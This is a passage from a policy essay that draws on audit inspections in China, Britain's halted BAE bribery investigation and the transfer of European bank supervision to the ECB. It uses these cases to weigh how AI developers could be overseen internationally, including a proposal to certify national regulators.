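The Senate had meanwhile passed a bill to shorten the deadline from three years to two, which would have brought the first bans forward to 2023. Congress enacted the change only in late December 2022, after China had admitted the inspectors. During the negotiations the shorter deadline was only a possibility, but a worrying one for companies that had already used up one year. It now mainly discourages China from going back on the agreement.

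On 12 August 2022, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, Sinopec, Sinopec's Shanghai petrochemical subsidiary, China Life Insurance and the aluminium producer Chalco. They cited the cost of the listings and the small volume of trading there. All five kept their listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so they lost much less by leaving New York than a company that depended on American investors would have.

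### What the two governments agreed

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed an agreement two weeks later, on 26 August. They did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and the two sides described it differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | The PCAOB alone decides, without consulting China | The regulators communicate thoroughly when planning inspections |
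| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep information as needed | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and transfer them |
| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors see it without redactions, but some of it on a "view only" basis | Chinese data laws govern access and transfer, and the regulators must agree on protection |

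The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an inspector can question an auditor directly while a Chinese official sits in the room, and can receive a complete file from the CSRC. The PCAOB faced the risk that the CSRC would use its position to delay or filter the material. The view-only procedure is a form of managed access, since it lets inspectors read material such as personal data without keeping a copy.

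CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022) reports that the CSRC described the agreement as based on "equivalence", because each side could inspect relevant audit firms in the other's territory. The Chinese right has little practical use, since hardly any American companies list in mainland China, but it allowed Beijing to present the inspections as cooperation between equals.

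### The inspections in Hong Kong

From September to November 2022, more than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PwC's Hong Kong firm. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the staff tested China's promises by choosing the kinds of audit it had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

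The inspectors began with five audits, then added two more, one from each firm, in which the firm had assisted another auditor. On the first day of fieldwork, one firm disclosed new information that led them to add an eighth. The late addition was a useful test because Chinese officials could not have prepared the file weeks in advance.

The staff also asked for two large batches of documents, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, and the Chinese authorities delivered both on time. The CSRC arranged for witnesses to testify on the dates the PCAOB had proposed. According to the PCAOB, nobody withheld or redacted anything it requested.

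On 15 December 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which reset the count towards a trading ban. SEC chair Gary Gensler said only that China had kept its promises "at least in 2022" (CCH, 2022). The PCAOB had an interest in declaring success, but also a reason to be strict, since members of Congress were watching for any concession.

The first results, published on 10 May 2023, were poor.

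| Firm | Audits reviewed | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| PwC Hong Kong | 4 | 3 (75%) |

A serious deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023) describes one audit in which the firm sampled changes to a client's software to see whether the client had approved them properly. The firm never checked that the list of changes was complete, so an unapproved change could have been missing from it. The PCAOB reported no case in which its review led a KPMG Huazhen client to correct its accounts.

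The percentages are weak evidence about the quality of Chinese auditing in general, because the PCAOB chose four of the 107 audits of American-listed companies that KPMG Huazhen had worked on, picking ones it thought were especially likely to have problems. PCAOB chair Erica Williams called the rates unacceptable but also said they were consistent with first inspections in other countries. KPMG Huazhen accepted the findings and said it had taken steps to address them, according to CNN (2023).

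The two firms' clients made up 40% of the market share of American-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The PCAOB (2023) expected its inspections to cover 99% by the end of 2023.

### What changed China's position

The threat of losing the American market best explains why China accepted the inspections. It had refused satisfactory inspections under several American and Chinese leaders, and changed its position only after the count towards a trading ban had begun. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March 2022, and the CSRC began helping it obtain documents in April, four months before the agreement. The Congressional Research Service also thinks the act probably prompted China to settle. American stock markets were worth 2.6 times as much as those of mainland China and Hong Kong combined, so Chinese companies could not easily have replaced them.

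Washington could also carry out the threat without serious harm to the country, because the Chinese companies made up only about 2.5% of the American market by value. A ban would still have hurt their shareholders.

Giving the CSRC a formal role probably made it easier for Beijing to accept the inspectors. Because all the papers passed through the CSRC, auditors did not have to breach Article 177, and officials could say that no foreign agency was collecting evidence on its own. The KPMG Huazhen report states that the PCAOB carried out the inspection "in cooperation with" the CSRC and the finance ministry. But the CSRC's role cannot explain the change by itself, because China also had a role under the earlier arrangements and still blocked adequate access.

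The departure of the five state-owned companies is harder to assess. Two weeks before the agreement, it removed some of the companies whose future papers Beijing would least have wanted foreigners to read. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2022 that none of the first audits selected were of companies managed by the central government. This fits the idea that China gave way once its most sensitive companies were safe from inspection.

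The five companies' withdrawal from New York may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept, but it probably did not produce the agreement. The CSRC was already helping American investigators in April, and the PCAOB says that its inspections that autumn covered large state-owned enterprises, though these could have been companies controlled by provinces or later additions to the first selection. The old audit files also still existed after the companies left. At KPMG Huazhen, the inspectors reviewed audits of financial years that mostly ended in 2021, when all five companies were still listed.

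China may have really feared exposing secrets, but other concerns evidently outweighed that fear, because the United States got the access it had demanded. The view-only procedure and the CSRC's role reduced the risk a little, and companies could reduce it further by keeping secrets out of the audit papers, since the PCAOB sees only what the auditor has kept. Even so, the penalty for refusing grew much more than the risk from inspection fell.

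Threatening to exclude a company from the market would be less effective in AI, since few countries could easily replace the leading models. The five withdrawals also suggest a problem for any inspector whose authority depends on market access, including the EU's AI Office, because a company with sensitive work can leave the market or never enter it. If a Chinese developer trained one model for foreign customers and another for the army, a foreign regulator could use market access to examine the first but would have little leverage to examine the second.

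The PCAOB's method may be easier to copy than its leverage. The board inspects the auditor's records without direct access to the client's books or managers. An international AI body could similarly examine the records of the laboratory that tested a model and leave the weights with the developer. It would learn whether the test was thorough, but it might miss a danger that the testers did not look for.

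### The arrangement in 2025 and 2026

American inspections in China have continued since the officials who negotiated them left their posts, and since an attempt to abolish the PCAOB failed in 2025. The House of Representatives voted to move the PCAOB's work to the SEC, but the Senate left the provision out of the final law.

In October 2026, PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the agency. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). In 2022, China required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong, so their presence in Shanghai suggests that China has become more comfortable with them.

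The PCAOB has also used its power to punish. Caixin reported in March 2024 that it had penalised three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm.

China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the visit as part of an effort to sustain the agreement while Washington examines it more closely. The American side insisted that it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access. China can still withhold permission under Article 177, and the PCAOB can at any time find again that China is obstructing inspections. After such a finding, Chinese companies would have two years before a trading ban, a year less than they had when Beijing last agreed to inspections.

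## Arms sales: Britain's halt to the bribery investigation of BAE Systems

American audit inspectors examined Chinese firms directly, whereas oversight through states relies on each government to police its own companies, including those it wants to protect.

In 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating whether BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, had paid bribes in connection with sales to Saudi Arabia. Britain had promised not to let economic interests or foreign relations influence such investigations, but it ended this one after Saudi representatives threatened to drop a large fighter order and stop cooperating on counterterrorism.

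### What the Anti-Bribery Convention requires

The promise was part of the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Britain ratified the convention in December 1998. Each country that joins must make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, and must itself investigate and prosecute companies that do.

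If only one country bans foreign bribery, its exporters are at a disadvantage. The United States passed such a ban on its own in 1977, and American companies complained that they lost contracts to European competitors that still paid bribes. A common ban spreads the burden across countries, but each government can still gain by enforcing the ban less strictly against its own exporters while the others prosecute theirs.

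Article 5 of the convention is meant to prevent this. The article, as published by the OECD, bars prosecutors from being influenced by "considerations of national economic interest", possible damage to relations with another country, or who the suspects are. It does not mention national security. Under the OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997), prosecutors keep their usual discretion but must use it for professional reasons, free of improper political influence. They may therefore drop a case because the evidence is weak, but not because the suspect is a major exporter.

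The convention's members review each other through the Working Group on Bribery, where every member sits. Experts from two countries question a third country's officials and draft a report, which the whole group adopts and publishes. The convention created no international prosecutor or court. According to *The Corner House Case and the Incomplete Incorporation of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (Rose, 2012), the group's recommendations are not binding, and it relies on dialogue and the threat to a country's reputation.

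### How the investigation ended

From 1985, BAE supplied Saudi Arabia with Tornado and Hawk jets under the Al-Yamamah contracts, which The Independent valued at £43 billion. The contracts were between the two governments, with BAE as the main contractor, so the British state was investigating a company over a sale the state itself had made.

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) opened its inquiry in July 2004. Documents quoted in the High Court's *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008) show growing pressure to close it. In October 2005, the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's lawyers asked the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, to stop the investigation because it would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and almost certainly cost Britain its "largest export contract in the last decade". The contract was a planned sale of Typhoon fighters, on which thousands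 of British jobs depended.

Goldsmith asked other ministers for their views and reminded them of Article 5. He had assured the Working Group in 2004 that he would not consider the factors Article 5 prohibits. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, replied that it might be possible to consider those factors when taking an "early view" of whether an investigation was viable. He then described the Typhoon sale and Saudi help against terrorism. The SFO official running the case advised that Article 5 would have no meaningful effect unless it applied however serious the predicted consequences. In January 2006, Goldsmith and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, decided to continue the investigation.

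The treaty had so far worked as its drafters intended. But by July 2006, the SFO was about to obtain records of Swiss bank accounts. A Saudi official then allegedly told the prime minister's chief of staff that unless the investigation stopped, there would be no Typhoon contract and the two countries' close intelligence and diplomatic relationship would end. The government did not dispute this account in court, although the judges noted that the official had not had a chance to give his own.

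In October, Goldsmith still thought it would be wrong to drop a sound case because of the threat. Helen Garlick, the SFO's assistant director, pointed out that ministers had made the same arguments a year earlier and the consequences they feared had not occurred.

Over the next two months, Wardle met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times. The ambassador told him that "British lives on British streets were at risk". On 8 December, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to Goldsmith that the investigation threatened national security. Blair acknowledged Article 5 and said that trade and diplomatic relations were not his main concern, but he mentioned the "critical difficulty" for the Typhoon negotiations. Wardle closed the investigation on 14 December and said he had given no weight to commercial interests.

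### The case for stopping

The government had a serious security argument for ending the investigation. Suicide bombers had killed 52 people in London on 7 July 2005, and British soldiers were fighting in Iraq. Officials responsible for intelligence advised that Saudi cooperation was fundamental to Britain's counter-terrorism strategy. Wardle said his instinct had been to stand up to the Saudi threat, but he had no independent way to check the officials' judgement. Garlick, who had been sceptical in October, asked in December how the SFO could defend its investigation if it "caused another 7/7".

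The prosecution might also have failed. BAE maintained that the Saudi state had approved its payments, which could have been a defence under British law at the time, and Goldsmith doubted that the SFO could prove bribery. Ministers therefore had to weigh a reported danger to life against a case that might collapse after years of work.

There were also reasons to doubt the threat. It came from a foreign official who was allegedly involved in the suspected bribery, just as investigators were about to see the bank records. The government's own advisers wrote that Saudi leaders had made counter-terrorism a top priority, so ending cooperation would have harmed Saudi Arabia too. The anti-corruption group Transparency International UK (2008) called the supposed threats to national security "barely credible". But the group could not see the intelligence, and even a small chance of another bombing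 might have justified stopping the investigation.

Closing the investigation protected both intelligence cooperation and the fighter sale, which went ahead in September 2007 when Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons, so it is hard to say which mattered more to ministers. The government had used both arguments without success a year before the closure. According to Wardle, the difference in late 2006 was that Saudi representatives had made direct threats and the danger seemed imminent. Wardle may well have acted only on security grounds, even if some of the ministers advising him also wanted the sale.

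### What the courts decided

Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the closure in court, and on 10 April 2008 the High Court ruled that Wardle had acted unlawfully. *Constitutional law* (2008), in New Law Journal, summarises the court's test as requiring him to show that everything reasonable had been done to resist the threat. The judges found that nobody had told the Saudis that such a threat could not succeed under British law. They reasoned that a threat is pointless if the official who receives it has no power to give in. The same reasoning supports strict treaty duties, but it does little to help a state if the other side carries out the threat anyway.

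The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling on 30 July 2008. It held that Wardle had the legal discretion to put protecting British lives ahead of the investigation. The judges did not assess for themselves how dangerous the threat was. Lord Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise on the facts before Wardle. Baroness Hale agreed that the decision was lawful but found it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official should feel obliged to yield to threats, according to New Law Journal's *Decision right, message wrong*.

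The Lords did not decide whether Article 5 allows an exception for national security. Parliament had never made Article 5 part of British law, so Lord Bingham reasoned that nobody could have challenged Wardle for ignoring it. But Wardle claimed to have followed it, and in earlier cases the courts had checked whether officials understood the treaties they claimed to follow. Lord Bingham declined to do so because no court had interpreted Article 5 before and the convention's members resolved their differences through the Working Group. Lord Brown went slightly further and called Wardle's interpretation tenable.

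Britain's interpretation relies on Article 5 not listing national security among the prohibited considerations. Wardle said he had considered the danger to the public, not the effect on relations with Saudi Arabia "per se". But that danger would have arisen only from a breakdown in those relations. Rose suggests that Article 5 presumably rules out security concerns about another state ending its cooperation, but not necessarily concerns that a trial would reveal the prosecuting country's own secrets. On her reading, Britain could more easily have dropped the case to protect an intelligence source than to keep Saudi goodwill.

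She adds that international law might excuse a breach in cases of necessity, a separate defence that is usually hard to establish. Without a limit of this kind, a foreign buyer could defeat Article 5 by adding a security threat to a commercial one.

Wardle told the court that he would have closed the investigation even if he had thought Article 5 forbade it. The treaty had influenced him and Goldsmith in January 2006, before the Saudi threat, but by December it would not have changed his decision.

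### What the other governments could do

The Working Group criticised the closure at its next meeting, in January 2007. In March, it had "serious concerns" about whether the decision was consistent with the convention (OECD, 2007) and ordered a special review of Britain. Canadian and French examiners spent three days in London in April 2008.

The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008) describes how much its examiners depended on British cooperation. They had sent 125 questions in advance, and the government left many unanswered, including some about BAE. They took much of their evidence from documents that the government had disclosed in the campaigners' lawsuit. Without that lawsuit, the Saudi threat might have stayed secret.

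The Working Group adopted the report in October 2008 and said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned". It urged Britain to pass a modern bribery law, make Article 5 apply at every stage of a case, and prevent the Attorney General from giving the SFO orders about individual foreign bribery cases.

The examiners did not say whether Britain had broken Article 5, because they thought a report on one country was the wrong place to interpret the article for all of them. The Lords had left the question to the Working Group, partly because they expected it to resolve differences in interpretation, so neither body answered it. Transparency International UK had complained in *TI (UK) regrets the end of the judicial review* (2008) that the ruling put the whole burden on the group. Rose thinks the Lords misunderstood the group's role, since it works by peer pressure and does not issue authoritative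 interpretations.

The examiners proposed that, even if national security is a permitted reason to stop a case, prosecutors should examine it more strictly when the government also has strong economic or diplomatic reasons to stop. They also proposed that ministers look for alternatives to dropping the case and avoid pressing the prohibited arguments on prosecutors. These steps would make a pretext harder to maintain, but prosecutors would still depend on the government's account of the danger.

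The Working Group could not fine Britain, reopen the investigation or take over the prosecution. It asked for quarterly progress reports and reserved the right to make further visits. It also warned that weak British law might lead business partners and development banks to check British companies more carefully (OECD, 2008). Such checks could have caused exporters some of the commercial harm the government wanted to avoid, though much less than losing the Typhoon sale.

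### The American case and the settlements of 2010

As the SFO prepared to close its investigation, Garlick warned Goldsmith that the United States or Switzerland might pursue the case. The US Department of Justice opened its own inquiry in 2007. BAE did a lot of business with the Pentagon and had assured American officials that it would follow anti-bribery rules, so prosecutors could charge it with making false statements to the US government.

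BAE announced settlements with both countries in February 2010.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted offence | Conspiracy to make false statements to the government and break arms export rules | Failure to keep adequate accounting records |
| Sales involved | Fighter deals, including those with Saudi Arabia | A radar system for Tanzania |
| Amount | $400 million fine | £30 million, of which £500,000 was a fine and the rest a payment for the benefit of Tanzania |

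BAE did not admit bribery in either case. The American fine was more than eight times the British total, and the American case covered payments connected with the Saudi deals that Britain had stopped investigating.

The United States was also harder for Saudi Arabia to threaten. British officials had written in 2006 that the Saudis saw the Americans as their main foreign partner, including on security. And the United States had less reason to protect BAE, which competed with American arms makers. This made it more willing to prosecute, but a government can point to such competition to question the motives of a country investigating its national champion.

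### The Bribery Act and the limits of reform

Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. The act created a specific offence of bribing foreign officials. It also made companies liable for bribes paid on their behalf unless they had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors no longer needed the Attorney General's consent to bring bribery charges.

The Working Group deserves some of the credit. It had asked for better legislation since 1999, but in 2005 the British government still insisted that its existing law complied with the convention and opposed a separate offence of foreign bribery. The government also faced pressure at home. Britain's Law Commission had called the law "uncertain and inconsistent" in 1998, and the campaigners' lawsuit kept the BAE case in the news.

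Enforcement also increased before the new law. Britain had brought no foreign bribery prosecutions by March 2007. By August 2008, the SFO had 17 open investigations and the City of London Police had seven. The first person convicted was the managing director of a security company, who received a suspended sentence for paying £83,000 to two Ugandan officials. Prosecuting him posed none of the risks that ministers saw in the BAE case, so his conviction is weak evidence of what Britain would do if another arms maker came under suspicion.

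The Bribery Act did not make Article 5 part of British law. Prosecutors' guidance now repeats the article, but Rose points out that their general code, which takes priority, still let them consider harm to international relations or national security. In 2008, the government had proposed giving the Attorney General an explicit power to stop SFO cases on security grounds, much like the US President's power to refuse chemical inspections, but Parliament did not enact it. This would at least have made clear who was responsible for using the power, whereas in the BAE case ministers supplied the reasons and Wardle formally made the decision.

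A treaty on AI could leave the same gap. If it required each government to investigate its own developers, a government whose army relied on one of them could cite national security and drop the investigation. The drafters could narrow the national security exception by distinguishing the government's own secrets from threats by an important customer, and by naming a body that must decide whether the exception applies. They could also let other countries where the developer does business investigate independently. The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic give it a role similar to that of American prosecutors in the BAE case, although the home government could still block access to the evidence.

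## Banks: transfer of supervision from euro-area governments to the European Central Bank

British ministers could press prosecutors to drop the BAE case because Britain was responsible for policing its own companies. Euro-area governments gave up that responsibility for their largest banks in November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising those banks directly. The ECB can send inspectors into a bank in Paris or Frankfurt without asking the French or German government, and it can withdraw the bank's licence.

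The transfer of bank supervision to the European Central Bank is the strongest counter-example to the refusals in the earlier cases, because few industries had enjoyed as much government protection as banking. But euro-area governments agreed to it during a financial crisis, in return for the prospect of shared rescue money, and Germany kept most of its small banks under national supervision.

### How governments protected their banks

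Banking nationalism is the tendency of governments to protect and promote their own banks. Bruegel's *Banking nationalism and European crisis* argues that it is often stronger than economic nationalism in other industries because governments and banks depend on each other. Governments guarantee some of what banks do, and banks lend to governments and the rest of the economy.

Governments could protect their banks through lenient supervision, since a national supervisor that made its banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. According to a history of European bank supervision by Bruegel (2024), American officials warned in 1991 that this could lead to "competition in laxity". Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, national supervisors judged that every European bank met its capital requirements, yet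 most banks had far too little capital. Of the 13 countries that used the euro at the time, only Finland avoided a blatant supervisory failure that ended in a government rescue.

National supervisors also had to approve large purchases of bank shares, and they often used this power to keep foreign buyers out. They were much less careful about purchases by their own champions. In 2007, Royal Bank of Scotland and the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis joined a consortium that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. British and Belgian authorities hardly examined the deal, partly because they liked to see their banks expand. The purchase contributed to the collapse of both banks a year later.

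In return, governments expected banks to lend to them. When investors became reluctant to buy some countries' bonds in 2011, officials pressed domestic banks to buy more. That December, French President Nicolas Sarkozy said each state could "turn to its banks", which would soon have plenty of cheap ECB loans.

Governments had already refused once to give up these advantages. In 1990, Europe's central bank governors proposed that the future ECB might supervise banks. The French Treasury led the opposition, with British and German support. The compromise was a clause in the Maastricht Treaty, which laid the basis for the euro, that allowed ECB supervision later if every government agreed.

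### Why the crisis of 2012 changed the bargain

The close relationship became dangerous when weak banks and indebted governments worsened each other's finances. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and holds €60 billion of its government's bonds. If the bonds lose 10% of their value, the bank stands to lose €6 billion, more than half its capital. The government may have to borrow to rescue the bank, so investors trust the government less and the bonds fall further.

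Ireland guaranteed almost all its banks' debt in September 2008, wrongly believing that the banks were solvent. Two years later, the cost forced it to seek outside help. Spain asked for help with its banks in June 2012. In the late summer of 2011, French banks had struggled to borrow dollars, and investors had begun to wonder whether the government could afford to support them. Some French Treasury officials concluded that the state might be safer if it were less closely tied to its banks.

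On 26 June 2012, the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy and Spain met secretly at a hotel at Charles de Gaulle airport. The euro area was setting up a common rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, and Germany had refused to let it put money directly into banks. Wolfgang Schäuble, the German minister, offered to allow this for Spanish banks if Europe created a genuine joint bank supervisor. Bruegel reports that he had good reason to expect France to refuse, but Emmanuel Macron, then an adviser to President François Hollande, accepted at once.

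Macron's government resisted binding EU rules for AI models in 2023, so his answer probably had more to do with the money than with a general liking for European supervision. Germany had good reason to ask for supervision in return, because a government that helps pay for another country's bank failures has an interest in how those banks are run. Without European supervision, a lenient national supervisor could let its banks take risks and leave foreign taxpayers to cover part of the losses.

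On 29 June 2012, euro-area leaders committed their governments to shared bank supervision in return for the possibility of joint funding for troubled banks. The Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012) provided that once an effective supervisor existed, the euro area's rescue fund "could, following a regular decision, have the possibility to recapitalize banks directly". An earlier draft had offered interim help, but the Finnish, Dutch and German leaders objected.

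They received another benefit much sooner. Bruegel argues that the promise of supervision helped the ECB take the action that ended the worst of the crisis that summer, more than two years before it began supervising banks.

Under the Maastricht clause, every EU government had to approve the regulation that resulted from the agreement. They did so in October 2013, after more than a year to reconsider, so the agreement was probably not an accident. Circumstances probably did affect its timing, since Schäuble may have misjudged France and Hollande's team had been in office for only a few weeks.

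### What the ECB does inside a bank

A joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and national authorities supervises each large bank. The team plans a year of checks, studies the bank's data and scores its risks. The ECB then decides how much capital the bank needs above the general minimum. The median addition is 2.3% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with €100 billion of such assets would need another €2.3 billion.

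The teams also rely on inspections. The ECB (2026) reports that it started 163 on-site inspections of large banks in 2025 and 77 investigations of the mathematical models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The model investigations found an average of 16 weaknesses each, almost half of them serious. Together, the inspections and investigations led to almost 63% of the corrective measures that supervisors issued to large banks that year.

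*Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* lets the ECB inspect banks' premises and withdraw their licences. The EU's AI Office has no stated power to enter premises.

Officials from a bank's home country work in the joint supervisory teams, and the national supervisor has a seat on the ECB board that prepares decisions, but the country cannot veto a decision about its own bank. France accepted a similar position when it let the AI Office supervise Mistral.

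Large banks have become safer under the ECB. Their main capital ratio rose from 11.1% at the end of 2013 to 16.0% at the end of 2024. In the 2025 stress test, which estimates how banks would cope with a severe recession, they finished with a ratio 3.5 percentage points higher than in the ECB's first review in 2014. Stricter rules and higher profits also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the transfer of supervision helped.

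### The small banks that Germany kept

Germany's savings banks and cooperative banks feared that a European supervisor would treat their special arrangements less favourably. In the negotiations, Germany insisted on a size threshold that would keep these banks under national control. *Internationalized Banking and National Preferences* connects this to the German government's long effort to protect them from the European Commission. Austria also has many small banks, but its finance minister publicly criticised the Germans as stubborn.

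The governments set the threshold for direct ECB supervision at €30 billion of assets. The ECB also directly supervises some smaller banks, such as the largest banks in small countries and any bank that asks the European Stability Mechanism for direct help. The ECB's *Supervisory banking statistics fourth quarter 2025* (2026) lists 17 directly supervised banks below the threshold.

| | Large banks | Smaller banks |
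|---|---|---|
| Number | 112 in January 2026 | 1,828 in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Share of banking assets | About 85% | About 15% |
| Daily supervision | ECB, with national staff | National authority, under ECB oversight |
| Licences | ECB | ECB |

According to the ECB, 77% of the smaller banks are in Germany and Austria. Smaller banks hold more than a third of all banking assets in Germany but only 1.5% in France. Germany thus obtained a large exemption from a rule that looks the same for every country.

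A size threshold for ECB supervision is reasonable in principle, because the failure of one small savings bank does not threaten the euro. But small banks can get into trouble together, as Spain's savings banks did before Spain asked for help in 2012. Many small German and Austrian banks also belong to schemes in which members support each other, so the size of a single bank is a poor measure of the risk. The ECB can partly address this by taking over the supervision of a smaller bank when it thinks this necessary.

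A size threshold would protect AI champions less well than the small banks Germany wanted to shelter. An AI champion is usually one of the largest developers, so it would exceed any sensible limit on computing power. A government that wanted to exempt it would need another criterion, such as military use.

### Germany's resistance to UniCredit

Governments still try to protect their banks, but they now have fewer ways to do so. In 2024, the Italian bank UniCredit quietly built up a stake in Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, and then bought shares that the German government was selling. The government had rescued Commerzbank during the financial crisis and still owns 13.3% of it. Both Commerzbank and the government opposed a takeover.

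On 15 October 2026, the ECB allowed UniCredit to own more than 30% of Commerzbank, according to Euronews' *Unicredit cleared by ECB to take control of Commerzbank* (2026). Before 2014, the German supervisor, which worked under the finance ministry's close oversight, would have made this decision. The ECB now makes such decisions, and it has long encouraged cross-border mergers and criticised politicians who obstruct them.

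Germany settled a month later, after UniCredit had secured almost 50% of Commerzbank. Gulf Times' *UniCredit, Germany reach deal on Commerzbank takeover* (2026) reports that UniCredit promised to keep its German business headquartered and listed in Frankfurt and to appoint Germans to its own board. The government dropped its demand to name two members of Commerzbank's supervisory board.

On 3 December, UniCredit's direct stake in Commerzbank rose to 46.3%, or 49.65% with financial instruments. UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, wants shareholders to replace most of their representatives on Commerzbank's supervisory board on 4 February and make him chairman. He plans to cut about 7,000 jobs, according to trend's *Unicredit stockt Commerzbank-Anteil weiter auf* (2026).

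German opposition won concessions and may have slowed the takeover. But the government had to bargain as a shareholder and a politically important host, and it did not control the supervisor that approved the purchase. German governments before the transfer of supervision could have resisted more effectively.

Banking remains national in other ways. The Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Europe wants banking champions but still protects national banks* estimates that about 75% of EU bank lending stays in the lender's home market, a share that has barely changed since the reform. Large banking groups also have more than €475 billion of capital and easily sold assets that they cannot move freely between subsidiaries in different countries.

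This is partly because governments shared supervision but not deposit insurance, which repays customers when a bank fails. The ministers at the airport left deposit insurance off the agenda because it was so sensitive in Germany, and it is still largely national. A country that may have to repay a local subsidiary's customers has good reason to keep the subsidiary's money at home, even if it trusts the ECB.

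### Which of these conditions exist for AI

Like a bank failure, an AI failure in one country can harm others. But euro-area governments knew this about banks for decades and gave up control of supervision only after bank failures had become too expensive for them. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have alarmed officials, but no government has come close to bankruptcy because of its AI champion.

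An AI disaster might also mainly harm a country other than the one that oversees the developer. Ireland and Spain suffered when their own banks failed, so protecting the banks harmed the state itself. If criminals used an American model to attack hospitals in Brazil, the United States would suffer little of the damage and would have less reason to change its policy than Ireland and Spain had.

There is no pooled money for AI either. Germany could ask for supervision because it had something Spain urgently needed. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 have nothing comparable to offer the United States or China. They could create a fund to compensate victims of AI accidents, but the two countries with the leading developers are rich enough to manage without it. The 21 countries' most valuable offer is probably access to their markets.

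The euro area also had a parliament, a court and a central bank in place, so it could set up the new supervisor in a little over two years. The United States and China have no common legislature that could write rules for AI developers, and no common court whose judgments would bind their companies.

The Maastricht clause would be easier to copy. Governments that reject AI inspectors today might still accept a treaty clause that lets them create an inspectorate later by unanimous vote, since each would keep a veto. The French Treasury and its allies gave up very little by accepting such a clause in 1991. When they needed a joint supervisor two decades later, they did not have to negotiate a new treaty.

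## Proposals to oversee AI companies through their governments

Euro-area governments let the European Central Bank send its own inspectors into their largest banks. The United States rejects that kind of authority over its AI developers, and China has never agreed to it. Some researchers have therefore designed schemes in which an international body checks governments and each government checks its own companies. Others would send international inspectors to the developers, and engineers are working on tests that would reveal less information to those inspectors.

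### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries that regulate their AI developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators, companies and academics, and each government would write them into its own law. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a developer would need one licence to operate and another for each large model. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

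Under this approach, a company would tell its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it will use before it trains a new model. The regulator would check that the training ran on that hardware, see the results of safety tests and set conditions for release. The international organisation would take no part in this process, but would later audit the regulator to check whether the country's law matches the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.

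If the country fails, it loses its certificate, and other members stop importing products that rely on its AI and stop selling it chips. A member that kept trading with it could lose its own certificate. This rule deals with a weakness of sanctions, which is that every government would like the others to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues admit that the rule would make the scheme harder to launch. Members might also stop enforcing it if a major market left.

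The design mainly addresses the fear of losing secrets. Trager and colleagues think that if an international body scrutinised the most advanced companies, those companies' techniques would probably spread to other countries. A national regulator can keep the sensitive material within the country.

Some of the problem remains, because the organisation needs technical knowledge to write good standards. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss models it should cover. The developer's government could recommend lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ without saying why, but other countries would have to take the recommendation on trust.

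### The aviation and money-laundering models

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation and publishes the results. It cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if their government's supervision falls short. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country's airlines can lose some of their most valuable routes after a poor result.

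ICAO also helps governments improve. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. The country resolved a significant safety concern. An AI organisation could offer similar help. Trager and colleagues would also let it monitor companies directly for governments that asked, which would suit a small country that could not afford its own testing institute.

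The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, assesses both the text of a country's laws and whether they achieve 11 defined results. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. An AI organisation would need a similar test of results, because a government could pass an excellent licensing law and then never refuse a licence.

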